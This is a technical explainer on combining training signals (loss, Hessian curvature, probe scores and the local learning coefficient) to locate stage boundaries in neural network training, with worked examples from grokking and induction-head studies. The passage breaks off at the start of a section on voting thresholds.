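# Combining several training signals to find stage boundaries in neural network training

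## Training stages, the signals that reveal them, and three ways to combine signals

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output, in many small steps to reduce the loss, a measure of its error. Progress is often uneven. A network may spend thousands of steps changing in one way, such as memorising its examples, and then begin to change in another. Researchers call each such period a stage, and the point where one stage gives way to the next a stage boundary. Locating the boundaries helps them choose which saved copies of the network to analyse and identify which events in training might have caused an ability to appear.

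Researchers infer stage boundaries from quantities such as the loss, the curvature of the loss surface, or how easily a simple classifier can read some feature inside the network, because they can't observe the boundaries directly. The inferred time of a boundary often depends on which quantity they use. To get a single division of training, they have to choose one quantity or combine several.

### A run that groks modular addition

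Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer, a small version of the architecture behind today's language models, to add two whole numbers modulo 113. The answer is the remainder when the sum is divided by 113. The network learned from 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and the researchers kept the rest for testing. Training ran for 40,000 epochs, or passes over the training pairs. Training accuracy soon reached 100%, but test accuracy stayed low and climbed to nearly 100% only after around 10,000 epochs. Researchers call this delayed rise in test accuracy, long after the network has fitted its training data, grokking.

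Suppose someone repeats this run and saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, every 100 epochs, for a total of 400 checkpoints. A signal is any number computed at every checkpoint, such as the test loss, so each signal here is a time series with 400 entries. A detector is a rule that turns one or more signals into a list of stage boundaries. Most sensible detectors would return a boundary near epoch 10,000 if they were given test accuracy. They would probably return a much earlier one as well if they were given the sum of the squared weights, because that sum starts to fall around epoch 1,400.

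The delay between the rise in training accuracy and the rise in test accuracy can differ between runs on the same task. *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) kept the data and architecture fixed and multiplied the initial weights by a factor. As the factor increased, modular addition moved smoothly from steady learning, where training and test accuracy rise together, to grokking, which began at a factor of about 0.4. Stage boundaries found in one run therefore can't be assumed to hold for the next.

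### Loss, curvature and probe scores

The loss is the easiest signal to obtain, since training already computes it. The training loss measures error on the examples the network learns from, and the test loss measures error on examples held back from training. Both are averages, so they can hide a change that affects few examples. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) point out in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that if a language model gained an ability such as arithmetic, the change in its loss curve would be microscopic. For this reason, researchers sometimes track the loss on one kind of example or at one position in the text.

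Curvature statistics describe the shape of the loss around a checkpoint. The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, and its eigenvalues give the curvature along a set of perpendicular directions in weight space. Two common summaries are the sharpness and the trace. Sharpness is the largest eigenvalue, which is the highest curvature in any direction. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) relates it to whether training stays stable at a given learning rate. The trace is the sum of the eigenvalues, so dividing it by the number of weights gives the mean curvature.

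A network with three million weights has a Hessian with nine trillion entries, far too many to write down. Both summaries need only products of $H$ with a vector, however, and software can compute such a product without forming the matrix. To find the largest eigenvalue, power iteration starts from a random vector, multiplies it by $H$, rescales it, and repeats until it lines up with the direction of strongest curvature. To find the trace, Hutchinson's estimator draws a vector $v$ whose entries are $+1$ or $-1$ at random and computes $v^{T}Hv$. The off-diagonal terms cancel on average and each diagonal entry counts once, so

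$$\mathbb{E}[v^{T}Hv] = \mathrm{Tr}(H).$$

*Momentum Streams for Optimizer-Inspired Transformers* (2026) uses 15 rounds of power iteration, and 10 random vectors to estimate the trace. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) applies the same trace estimator to 50,000 input sequences at each training checkpoint. The random vectors and the data sample both add some noise. The repeated matrix-vector products also take a lot of compute for large models, so *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature* proposes a substitute that takes less.

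A probe score measures how accurately a simple classifier can predict a label from a network's activations (its intermediate values). The researcher freezes a checkpoint, runs labelled inputs through it, records the activations at some layer, and trains the classifier on them. The classifier's accuracy on fresh inputs is the score. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on network internals, recounts how early probing studies tested whether a layer's activations held information about syntactic categories, semantic roles or sentence length. It also warns researchers to consider carefully what they can conclude from finding information in a network. A network can carry a feature in its activations without using it. Probe scores are also limited for dating stages because a probe tracks only a feature chosen beforehand, so its scores can stay flat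 through a large change elsewhere in the network.

### The local learning coefficient

The Hessian describes only the quadratic part of the loss surface. Neural networks have many directions in weight space along which that part vanishes, because the loss either does not change or rises too slowly to give a nonzero second derivative. Mathematicians call such a surface degenerate. The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how degenerate the surface is near a given setting of the weights. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) developed it from singular learning theory, Sumio Watanabe's theory of statistical models in which many parameter settings produce the same function.

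The definition concerns volume. Let $w^*$ be a local minimum of the expected loss $L$, and let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss exceeds $L(w^*)$ by less than $\epsilon$. As $\epsilon$ shrinks to zero,

$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\,(-\log \epsilon)^{m-1}.$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the LLC, $c$ is a constant, and the multiplicity $m$ is a positive whole number that equals 1 in the simplest cases. A lower $\lambda$ means that more volume remains as the tolerance tightens, so the surface is more degenerate. Lau and colleagues informally interpret $\lambda$ as the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights when an already small error is halved.

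For the bowl $L = w_1^2 + w_2^2$, the settings with loss below $\epsilon$ form a disc of area $\pi\epsilon$, so the LLC, $\lambda$, is 1. An ordinary bowl in $d$ dimensions has $\lambda = d/2$, with each direction contributing 1/2. A direction along which the loss rises as the fourth power contributes 1/4, and an unused direction contributes nothing. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses examples like these to distinguish degeneracy from curvature. Making a bowl ten times steeper multiplies its Hessian trace by ten but does not change its LLC. The surfaces $w_1^4 + w_2^4$ and $w_1^2 w_2^4$ both have a Hessian of zeros at the origin, but their LLCs are 1/2 and 1/4. Curvature statistics and the LLC can therefore give different results for purely mathematical reasons, even if both are measured perfectly.

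Nobody can measure $V(\epsilon)$ directly in a space of millions of dimensions. Lau and colleagues work instead with the free energy, the negative logarithm of an integral that grows with the amount of low-loss volume around $w^*$. With $n$ training examples and training loss $L_n$, the free energy is approximately $nL_n(w^*) + \lambda \log n$. Its leading terms also match the average of $nL_n(w)$ over weights sampled at an inverse temperature $\beta = 1/\log n$, a setting that controls how strongly the sampling favours low loss. Equating the two and solving for $\lambda$ gives the estimator:

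$$\hat{\lambda}(w^*) = n\beta\left[\,\mathbb{E}[L_n(w)] - L_n(w^*)\,\right].$$

The estimate is $n\beta$ times the amount by which the average sampled loss exceeds the loss at the checkpoint. The average is over weights $w$ drawn with probability proportional to $\exp\{-n\beta L_n(w) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2\}$, where the $\gamma$ term keeps the samples near the checkpoint. We can check the formula on the simple surfaces. If the pull toward the checkpoint is weak, samples spread further along a shallow quadratic direction than along a steep one, so the average rise in loss is $1/(2n\beta)$ in both cases. Multiplying by $n\beta$ gives the half unit that the definition requires.

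The samples come from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a random walk through weight space. Each step moves the weights slightly downhill using the gradient from a small random batch of data, pulls them back toward the checkpoint, and adds Gaussian noise. Lau and colleagues tested the estimates on deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear operations and whose true coefficients can be calculated from a formula. The estimates were accurate in networks with up to 100 million parameters. Other architectures have no known true values, so researchers compare estimates with each other, as a detector does for neighbouring checkpoints.

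### Why LLC estimates are noisy

The random walk is short and its outcome varies. For each checkpoint of a language model with about three million parameters, Hoogland and colleagues ran 20 walks of 200 steps, which took around 200 hours for all the checkpoints on one data-centre processor. They reused one random seed at every checkpoint so that each estimate had the same noise and batches. This gave a smoother curve of the same overall shape, but it does not remove any error that all the checkpoints share.

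The estimate also depends on the settings of the walk. If the step is too small, the estimate has not settled when the walk ends; if the gradient term is too large, the estimate explodes; if the pull toward the checkpoint is too weak, the walk escapes to a region of lower loss. Hoogland and colleagues found that settings that work well at the end of training may fail earlier, which is a problem for a signal meant to be compared across training. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025), a study of small grokking models, calls the measurement "extremely non-trivial" and reports tuning all the sampler's settings for stability. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, show that the usual convergence theorems for such samplers rest on assumptions that fail even for deep linear networks. They compared five samplers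 on networks with known coefficients and found that a variant of SGLD that rescales the step separately for each weight represented the local geometry most faithfully.

Evaluating the loss on small batches adds noise of its own. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, measured this noise for a related estimator that uses the variance of the sampled losses instead of their average. In small networks learning to recognise handwritten digits, batch noise made up an estimated 77.5% of the raw variance at epoch 40. With this noise subtracted, the signal in all five runs fell to a trough in mid-training and then rose again, whereas the raw signal declined between epochs 40 and 100. A detector that searches for turning points would therefore find this boundary only in the corrected signal. The 77.5% figure does not apply directly to the estimator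 of Lau and colleagues, where batch noise mostly averages out and causes scatter more than bias.

The hardest problem is that the LLC is defined only at a local minimum, and a checkpoint from the middle of training is usually not one. If the loss still slopes downhill, the walk finds weights with lower loss than the checkpoint, and the difference in the estimator becomes negative. *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) gives this explanation for negative estimates, since a true LLC cannot be negative. Cai works out the extreme case, a straight slope with gradient $g$. With $t = n\beta$ and a sampling radius $h$, the estimator returns $-t^2h^2\lVert g\rVert^2$, which depends on the steepness of the slope and a setting of the sampler and does not measure degeneracy. Hoogland and colleagues still obtained stable estimates throughout training when they made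 the pull toward the checkpoint strong enough, but they describe why this works as an open problem. In mid-training, it is therefore safer to treat the estimate as a reproducible signal than as the value of $\lambda$.

### From one signal to a list of boundaries

Hoogland and colleagues place boundaries at plateaus. They fit a smooth curve to the LLC estimates with a Gaussian process, compute its slope with respect to the logarithm of training time, and mark a boundary wherever the slope reaches zero. Because a curve can level off without becoming completely flat, they also accept points where the absolute slope has a local minimum below a small tolerance. In their two-layer language model, this put boundaries at about steps 900, 6,500 and 17,000, with another between steps 6,500 and 17,000. The results depend on the spacing of the checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, the tolerance, and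 the choice between plain and logarithmic time. Once these are fixed, the procedure requires no human judgement. In five runs from different random starts, it found the same first four stages each time, but in three runs it split the last stage further.

Changepoint detection, a branch of statistics, takes another route. A changepoint is a time at which the statistical behaviour of a series changes. Truong, Oudre and Vayatis (2018), in *Selective review of offline change point detection methods*, describe a large family of methods that choose the division with the lowest total cost, where the cost of a segment measures how badly a simple model fits it. If the simple model is a constant, the cost is the squared distance from the segment's mean, a choice that goes back to work by Page in 1954 according to *Change Point Detection by Cross-Entropy Maximization* (2020). For a signal $y_1, \dots,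 y_T$ and changepoints $t_1 < \dots < t_K$, with $t_0 = 0$ and $t_{K+1} = T$, the method solves

$$\min_{K,\;t_1<\dots<t_K}\;\; \sum_{k=0}^{K}\;\sum_{t=t_k+1}^{t_{k+1}} \left(y_t - \bar{y}_k\right)^2 \;+\; \rho K,$$

where $\bar{y}_k$ is the mean of the segment after $t_k$ and $\rho$ is a penalty for each changepoint. Without the penalty the best division would cut between every pair of unequal neighbours and fit the noise perfectly. Truong and colleagues note the opposite danger as well: too large a penalty leaves only the biggest changes, or none.

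In a simplified version of the grokking run, test accuracy is 0 at the first 100 checkpoints and 1 at the remaining 300. A single segment has mean 0.75 and total squared error 75. Adding a changepoint after checkpoint 100 reduces the error to zero but adds a penalty of $\rho$, so the method places the boundary whenever $\rho$ is below 75.

Finding the best way to divide 400 checkpoints does not require trying all $2^{399}$ divisions. The best division up to checkpoint $t$ consists of the best division up to some earlier $s$, plus one last segment from there to $t$. Working forward and storing each best result therefore solves the problem exactly, with about 80,000 segment costs to compute. The PELT algorithm, from *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost* (2011), speeds this up by discarding any $s$ that can no longer be the last changepoint in a best division;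 *Changepoint Detection As Model Selection* (2026) sets out the condition for doing so. The speedup matters little for a few hundred checkpoints. Exactness is more useful, because it means that a disagreement between two signals cannot come from a poor search.

The two rules define a boundary differently. If a signal is flat, rises steeply, and is flat again, the plateau rule marks the flat parts and treats the rise as a stage. The changepoint rule with constant segments puts its boundary inside the rise and treats the flat parts as stages. It can also divide one long, smooth decline into several supposed stages when the penalty is low, because splitting a straight ramp in half removes about three quarters of its squared error. Fitting a sloping line to each segment avoids this. Because the two rules can give different boundaries for the same curve, a comparison between signals has to use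 the same rule for all of them.

### Two transitions that serve as known cases

Judging a detector requires a known transition, which is a change whose timing is established by evidence other than the detector's own output. Two such transitions come up often.

The older is the formation of induction heads. An attention head is a component of a transformer that carries information from earlier positions in a text to later ones. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token (a word or word fragment) and raises the probability of the token that followed it. Olsson and colleagues examined 34 transformers and found that in models with more than one layer these heads appear abruptly, at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. In the same window the models become much better at using context. Their advantage in predicting the 500th token over the 50th grows from less than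 0.15 nats (a unit of information) to about 0.4, and the training loss curve has a small bump.

An experiment supports a causal link. Ordinary one-layer models cannot form induction heads, which need two layers. When the researchers altered the architecture so that one layer was enough, one-layer models acquired the ability too, and deeper models acquired it earlier. The timing is less certain than the mechanism, because the large models had only about 15 checkpoints and the researchers selected the window from the slope of the context measure, which is itself a signal.

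The other case is the modular-addition run. Nanda and colleagues found that the trained network turns each number into angles on a circle, at five key frequencies, and adds the angles with trigonometric identities. This let them track the mechanism through training. Restricted loss is the loss after removing everything except the key frequencies from the network's output, and it falls as the mechanism improves. Excluded loss is the training loss after removing only the key frequencies, and it rises as the network comes to depend on them. Using these and a few related measures, they divided the run into memorisation (epochs 0 to 1,400), circuit formation (1,400 to 9,400) and cleanup (9,400 to 14,000), when the network loses what it had memorised. Test accuracy jumps during cleanup, after the mechanism has formed.

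These dates rest on an understood mechanism, but the researchers read them off curves that change gradually, so a detector's error of a few hundred epochs may not be meaningful. Excluded loss also helped to define the phases, so if a detector takes it as input, testing that detector against these dates is partly circular.

### Where the signals can meet

Suppose now that the researcher has four signals from the 400 checkpoints: test loss, Hessian trace, a probe score and the LLC estimate. Boundary-level combination runs a separate detector on each signal, then merges the lists of boundaries. For example, it might keep a boundary if three of the four detectors place one within a tolerance window, the largest gap in training time at which two boundaries still count as the same. The method is simple, and the researcher can still check which signals supported each boundary. But it misses a change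 that appears in every signal if the change is slightly too faint for each detector.

Score-level combination merges the signals before any boundaries are chosen. Most detectors first compute a score at each checkpoint, such as the steepness of the curve or the reduction in fit error from a cut at that point. One can put these scores on a common scale, average them and look for peaks in the average. Faint changes in four signals at the same checkpoint may then produce a clear peak.

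Signal-level combination analyses all the signals jointly from the start. Each checkpoint becomes a list of four numbers, one per signal, and a single method divides the resulting series into stages. That method can be changepoint detection or a hidden Markov model, in which each checkpoint belongs to one of a few unobserved states with typical signal values. Joint analysis can use the way signals move together, but it requires assumptions about their relative scale and noise, which matter to some degree when one of the signals is an LLC estimate.

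All of these approaches have to deal with lag, the delay between two signals' responses to the same underlying change. In the modular-addition run, excluded loss begins to rise at epoch 1,400 and test loss begins to drop at about epoch 9,400. Averaging the two would give epoch 5,400, in the middle of circuit formation, where no stage begins or ends. Keeping both epochs would be more accurate and would help the researcher understand how grokking works.

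The baseline for a combination of signals is the best single signal, the one whose detector comes closest to the known transitions. A researcher can choose that signal in advance, based on other runs, or in hindsight, after seeing the results. A signal chosen in hindsight is much harder to beat, because the choice relies on results that nobody has when dating transitions in a new run. Either comparison tests whether combining signals recovers known transitions more accurately than the best signal alone, or averages away real differences.

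## How loss, curvature, learning coefficient and probes disagree on the same training run

Two signals from the same training run can disagree about a stage boundary in four ways. The boundary may appear in only one of them. It may appear in both, but with a lag in one. It may have a different shape in each, such as a jump in one and a plateau or bend in the other. Finally, noise may shift a boundary in one signal or create a false one. Averaging the signals helps with noise but can do harm in the other three cases.

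Two small networks provide examples of all four. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2025) tracked the loss, the LLC and many other signals over the same runs, and also the Hessian for one of the networks. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* is the later version of the study whose plateau rule appeared above.

### Ten stages in two small transformers

The larger network, the language model, is a two-layer attention-only transformer with about three million parameters. The smaller one has about 50,000 parameters and performs linear regression in context. Each of its input sequences contains input-output pairs that follow one random linear rule, plus some noise, and the network has to predict the output for the next input. Every sequence has a new rule, so the network can do well only by inferring it from the examples in that sequence.

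The researchers divided both runs with the plateau rule, which marks the points where the smoothed LLC curve levels off. They measured the curve's slope against logarithmic time because the LLC, like the loss, changes more slowly as training goes on. In the table, LM is the language model and LR is the linear regression model.

| Stage | Steps | Change in test loss | Change in LLC | What changes in the network |
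|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Predicts from the current token alone |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Learns common longer sequences and uses token positions |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Previous-token heads begin to form |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads form |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | No significant change found |
| LR1 | 0–1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | Predicts the average answer, zero, whatever the examples |
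| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | Learns to infer the rule from the examples |
| LR3 | 40,000–126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | Specialises in typical inputs; many normalisation weights near the output go to zero |
| LR4 | 126,000–320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | The same collapse spreads to earlier layers |
| LR5 | 320,000–500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | Final convergence |

The researchers used the LLC to set the stage boundaries, then looked for changes in behaviour or structure that coincided with each stage. Searching enough measures can turn up matches by chance, but some of these matches are hard to explain that way. Around step 900, the model's predictions come closest to the frequencies of two-token sequences in the data, and until then, removing its information about token positions barely changes the loss. The measures of induction heads come from earlier work by Olsson and colleagues, so they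 were not designed to fit these boundaries.

The regression model's stages recur even more consistently than the language model's. All five training runs went through the same five stages with very little variation, so the boundaries are unlikely to be accidents of one run.

### Boundaries that some signals miss

The test loss falls in every stage of both runs, so the direction of its change never marks a boundary. Hoogland and colleagues report that two of the regression model's four boundaries, at steps 1,000 and 40,000, are clearly visible in the loss. None of the language model's boundaries are clearly visible in it. The late regression boundaries are hard to see partly because the last three stages account for less than 6% of the total fall in loss. The LLC changes more, falling by about a third of its earlier gain during LR3 and LR4.

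Curvature statistics miss boundaries too. The researchers computed the trace and the largest eigenvalues of the regression model's Hessian on a batch of 1,024 samples. Curvature and the LLC rise together early in LR2. Curvature starts to fall around step 20,000, but the LLC keeps rising until step 40,000. Both then fall until about step 120,000, when curvature starts to rise again. The researchers report that the Hessian statistics miss three of the four LLC boundaries. The one they detect is presumably at step 126,000, close to the second turn in curvature. The researchers attribute the misses to the steepest directions dominating these statistics and hiding the finer changes in degeneracy that affect the LLC.

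That count takes the LLC's boundaries as the reference. The turn in curvature near step 20,000 has no LLC boundary beside it, so it could be a false alarm or a boundary that the LLC misses. Deciding which would require independent evidence of what changes in the network at that step. The comparison also covers only the regression model, so the Hessian might do better or worse on the language model.

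A single LLC curve for the whole network can hide events. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) studies the same kind of two-layer language model one attention head at a time. Its weight-refined LLC lets the random walk move only the chosen head's weights. The curves for different heads start similar and then separate. Heads of the same type, such as induction heads, tend to have curves with similar shapes and turning points, and a standard clustering algorithm sorted the curves into groups that matched the heads' types.

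The turning points differ between the groups of heads, so no single list of boundaries fits every head. Wang and colleagues report that even the two induction heads acquire in-context learning at different times, although both fall within a single stage on the whole-model curve. The per-head curves have the same uncertainties as ordinary LLC estimates, so the researchers trust the ranking of the heads more than the values themselves.

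Someone who knows what to look for can often find a signal that shows a boundary other signals miss. For example, a score based on two-token frequencies makes the end of LM1 easy to see, but designing that score requires knowing that the model learns such frequencies. The LLC and the Hessian can be used without knowing what the model learns, so they are more useful for discovering stages but less useful for explaining them.

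### Signals that respond at different times

The induction circuit in the language model shows how far one signal can lag behind another. Its induction heads, in the second layer, rely on previous-token heads in the first. A composition score measures how much one head reads from the part of the network's internal state that another head writes to. Among the heads that later formed the circuit, Hoogland and colleagues saw composition begin near the start of LM2, soon after step 900. The first-layer heads' attention to the previous token began to rise in LM3, after step 6,500. The prefix-matching score measures how strongly a head attends back to what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. It began to rise in LM4, after step 8,500, and in-context performance improved during the same stage.

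One could therefore date the circuit to around 900, 6,500 or 8,500, and each date would be correct for a different part of its construction.

Probe results can also change long before the loss does. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on ten tasks, including binary addition, multiplication and several graph problems, across 18,544 training runs. In six of the tasks, the best loss achievable with a given amount of compute barely improved over a wide range of compute and then fell abruptly. The same slow-then-fast pattern also appeared within single training runs.

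The researchers used linear probes to look for the intermediate results that a textbook algorithm would compute. For addition, one of these is the carry, the digit that passes from one column to the next. They trained a separate probe at each token position and layer, and did the same on networks with random weights as a baseline. Several features, which the researchers call quiet features, became readable during the slow phase. Others, which they call loud features, became readable only when the loss fell or afterwards, such as the start time of each activity in a scheduling task.

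To test whether the network uses its quiet features, Naidu and colleagues removed each one from the activations. If a probe computes $w^{\top}x + b$ from the activations $x$, they replaced $x$ with

$$x^* = x - \frac{w^{\top}x+b}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w,$$

which is the smallest change that leaves the probe at even odds between its two labels. They compared the effect with that of removing a random direction. Removing the carry lowered test accuracy by a further 41, 50 and 75 percentage points for numbers of 16, 32 and 64 bits. In breadth-first search, which visits the points of a graph in order of distance, removing the queue of points still to visit cost 44 points.

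The results were less consistent for the next digit of the first number in the addition task. Removing this feature did not reduce performance at 16 bits, but reduced it by 93 points at 32 bits and 6 points at 64. In the 16-bit network, a probe could accurately identify when the feature formed even though the answer does not depend on it, at least along the direction the probe found.

Another limit of the ablations is that accuracy can fall by 75 points only in a network that has already mostly solved the task. They therefore show that the finished network uses the carry, but not that the carry's early appearance caused the later fall in loss. The researchers suggest that the loss falls later because an answer may need several intermediate results at once, so the loss stays nearly flat until the last of them is in place. If that's right, the probe detects when the network learns one of these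 results, while the drop in loss marks when it has learned them all.

The lag can also vary within a single feature. In addition and multiplication, the probes succeeded first at early positions in the answer, but in breadth-first search, later positions generally came first when the researchers compared runs of different lengths. Averaging the probe score over all positions would hide this order and show a single gradual rise.

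In the regression model, the Hessian's turn at step 20,000 and the LLC's turn at step 40,000 could be one event with a lag, or two events. For the carry, an ablation connects the early signal to the ability that appears later. No similar experiment connects the two turns in the regression model, and their closeness on a logarithmic scale is not enough to treat them as one boundary.

### Plateaus, jumps and bends

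A boundary can also take different forms in different signals. At step 6,500, the language model's LLC peaks and begins to fall, while its loss keeps decreasing. Searching for turning points would find this boundary in the LLC but not in the loss, and searching for jumps would miss it in the LLC.

Even the LLC curve alone has two kinds of boundary. At steps 6,500 and 8,500 in the language model, and at steps 40,000 and 320,000 in the regression model, the LLC changes direction, so its slope passes through zero. The other four boundaries separate two rises or two falls. The curve only levels off there, so its slope may never reach zero, and whether the boundary is detected depends on how close to zero the slope must be. When Hoogland and colleagues relaxed this tolerance for the regression model, they found several additional candidate boundaries.

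The choice between plain and logarithmic time also affects the two forms differently. The slopes on the two time scales are related by

$$\frac{d\hat\lambda}{d\log t} = t\,\frac{d\hat\lambda}{dt},$$

so an exact zero on one scale is a zero on the other. A point where the slope is merely small can move, because the factor $t$ changes where the local minimum lies. The boundaries at the turns are therefore more robust than those at steps 900, 1,000, 17,000 and 126,000. A combination method that gives every LLC boundary the same weight ignores this difference.

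An early version of the study, from 2024, used a second signal, which the researchers called essential dynamics. It shows stage boundaries as bends in a curve. They ran a fixed set of inputs through every checkpoint and recorded each checkpoint's outputs as one long list of numbers. They then used principal component analysis to find the few directions in which these lists varied most over training. With three directions, the checkpoints trace a curve in three-dimensional space, and plotting each pair of directions gives three two-dimensional views of it.

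In each view the researchers looked for vertices, points where the curve follows a circle unusually closely. A curve $\gamma(t)$ has a vertex at $t_0$ if there is a centre $Q$ for which

$$\frac{d^i}{dt^i}\,\lVert\gamma(t)-Q\rVert^2 = 0 \quad\text{at } t=t_0,\ \text{for } i=1,2,3.$$

For example, the parabola $\gamma(t)=(t,\,1-t^2)$ has a vertex at its tip, where $t=0$. The squared distance from $Q=(0,\tfrac12)$ to $\gamma(t)$ is $\tfrac14+t^4$, which barely changes near the tip. A vertex in one view can be an accident of the projection, and principal component analysis produces similar curves even from a random walk. The researchers therefore required vertices to occur at the same time in all the views, with centres that fitted together, and called such a point a form.

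In the regression model, forms in the essential dynamics supported three of the four LLC boundaries, at steps 1,000, 40,000 and 126,000. An additional form suggested that LR4 might consist of two shorter stages. The LLC describes the loss surface around the weights, while essential dynamics describes what the network outputs, so their agreement is stronger evidence than agreement between two closely related measures.

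The researchers compared the signals but did not formally combine them. They set the stage boundaries using only the local learning coefficient (LLC), then marked the forms from essential dynamics on the same timeline to see how well they aligned. They gave no rule for how close a form had to be to a boundary to count as support, or for whether a form without an LLC boundary could create a new stage. The method in the 2025 version no longer includes essential dynamics.

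### Noise that looks like a boundary

LLC estimates vary between random walks, and averaging several walks reduces the variation. For the regression model, Hoogland and colleagues used 10 walks per checkpoint and found that the standard deviation between full estimates with different random seeds was 4.2, averaged over training. The LLC's rise of 149 during LR2 and fall of 44.1 during LR4 are far larger than this. Its final rise of 3.56 is smaller, so we can't tell from the data whether the LLC rises or levels off after step 320,000. The plateau rule would place a boundary there in either case.

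The rule suggests that LM5, at the end of the language model's run, might contain further stages. The researchers drew no conclusions from this, probably again because the estimates there are very noisy.

Noise can make one signal appear to lag behind another. In *The Ignition Index*, Rahbar (2026) measured how abruptly information becomes readable as text passes through the layers of a language model. Probes at every layer attempt a linguistic task, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical. The index is the steepness of an S-shaped curve fitted to the probes' accuracy across layers. Its name comes from a theory of consciousness in which information "ignites" once it passes a threshold.

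Rahbar predicted that the index would jump when induction heads formed during training. To test this, he applied the PELT changepoint algorithm to 19 checkpoints of two models from Pythia, a family of openly released language models. In the 410-million-parameter model, PELT found a changepoint at step 256, with a mean index of 39.57 before it and 66.02 after. Rahbar says induction heads form at about step 2,000 and concludes that the index reveals an earlier, separate transition. PELT found no changepoint in the 1.4-billion-parameter model.

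The evidence for an earlier transition is weak. The date of step 2,000 comes from Olsson and colleagues, and Rahbar did not measure induction heads in the Pythia runs. The index also peaks at step 1,000 with a value near 300, the maximum the fitting procedure allows, which Rahbar considers a likely artefact. This value has a large influence on the result. If the later segment consists of the ten checkpoints from step 256 onwards, their average is about 66 with the peak and about 40 without it, and 40 is almost exactly the mean before the changepoint.

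The missing changepoint in the larger model is also hard to interpret, and it doesn't establish that the model lacks a stage boundary. The model's index lies between 100 and 291 from step 128 to step 1,000 and drops close to zero from step 4,000 onwards, but Rahbar again suspects that the high values are fitting artefacts. PELT also had few checkpoints with which to tell a change from scatter.

The index does respond to something real, since across 11 fully trained models it averaged 113.1 with correct labels and 11.8 after Rahbar shuffled the labels. The problem is treating single values from a few checkpoints as a time series. Noise scatters the LLC estimates around a typical value, whereas in the index it occasionally produces a huge outlier. A method that minimises squared errors handles the scatter well, but a single outlier can move or create a boundary.

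### Which disagreements averaging can remove

A simple model separates noise from lag. Suppose $m$ signals respond to a change at time $\tau$, and signal $i$ puts the boundary at

$$t_i = \tau + \ell_i + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $\ell_i$ is its lag and $\varepsilon_i$ is random error with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The average of the boundaries contains the average lag in full, however many signals there are. The variance of its random error is

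$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{m}\right),$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the errors of any two signals. With four signals and independent errors, the standard deviation halves. With $\rho = 0.5$ it falls by only about a fifth. Signals from the same run can easily share errors, because they come from the same checkpoints and often from the same evaluation data.

Random error is the part of the disagreement that combining signals can reduce, provided that the errors are partly independent and free of extreme outliers. Repeating a measurement on the same checkpoints with new random walks or new probe data helps to identify this error, because the noise will change but a real lag will remain. Repeating the training run is a further test. In the regression model, Hoogland and colleagues found that the boundaries came at slightly different times in different runs but in the same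 order.

A lag that remains after these checks is evidence of how an ability develops. The order in which composition, previous-token attention and prefix matching appear shows how the network builds an induction circuit, and averaging their dates would hide that order. Some differences in shape come only from the detection rule, and a researcher can remove them by choosing a suitable detector for each signal. Others reflect the stage itself. A rising LLC often accompanies new structure, and a falling one may mean that the network is simplifying what it has already learned, although the researchers have no firm explanation for the fall in LM3.

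Missing boundaries are the hardest to classify, because a signal may fail to show a boundary due to noise or because it does not respond to that kind of change. For example, the loss does not clearly show the regression model's boundary at step 320,000, essential dynamics did not corroborate it, and the Hessian apparently missed it. A majority vote among these signals would discard the boundary, even though the LLC showed the same stages in all five runs, which makes chance an unlikely explanation.

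## Voting on boundaries and averaging detector scores

A majority vote can discard a real boundary that only one signal shows, but it can also remove many false ones. The balance depends on how many detectors there are, how reliable each one is, and whether they make the same mistakes. The arithmetic is simple and also helps explain when averaging the detectors' scores works better than voting.

### Voting step by step

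The procedure needs a tolerance window and a minimum number of votes, $k$, out of $m$ detectors.

1. Run each detector and list the boundaries it returns.
2. Put all the boundaries in order of training time.
3. Start a group at the earliest boundary and add every later one within the tolerance window of it. Start a new group at the next boundary, and continue to the end of the run.
4. Count the detectors that have a boundary in each group. A detector with two boundaries in a group still has one vote.
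5. Keep the groups with at least $k$ votes, and place one boundary at the median time of each.

Suppose five detectors analyse a run with a tolerance window of 1,000 epochs. Detector A returns boundaries at epochs 1,400 and 9,300, B at 9,500, C at 1,700 and 9,900, D at 5,200 and 9,600, and E at 1,500. The boundaries form three groups, with three votes around epoch 1,500, one at 5,200 and four around 9,500. If $k=3$, the result is two boundaries, at epochs 1,500 and 9,550.

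Step 3 measures the distance from the first boundary in the group. If it measured from the latest one, a series of boundaries, each 900 epochs after the previous one, could form a single group that covers most of the run.

### How many votes to require

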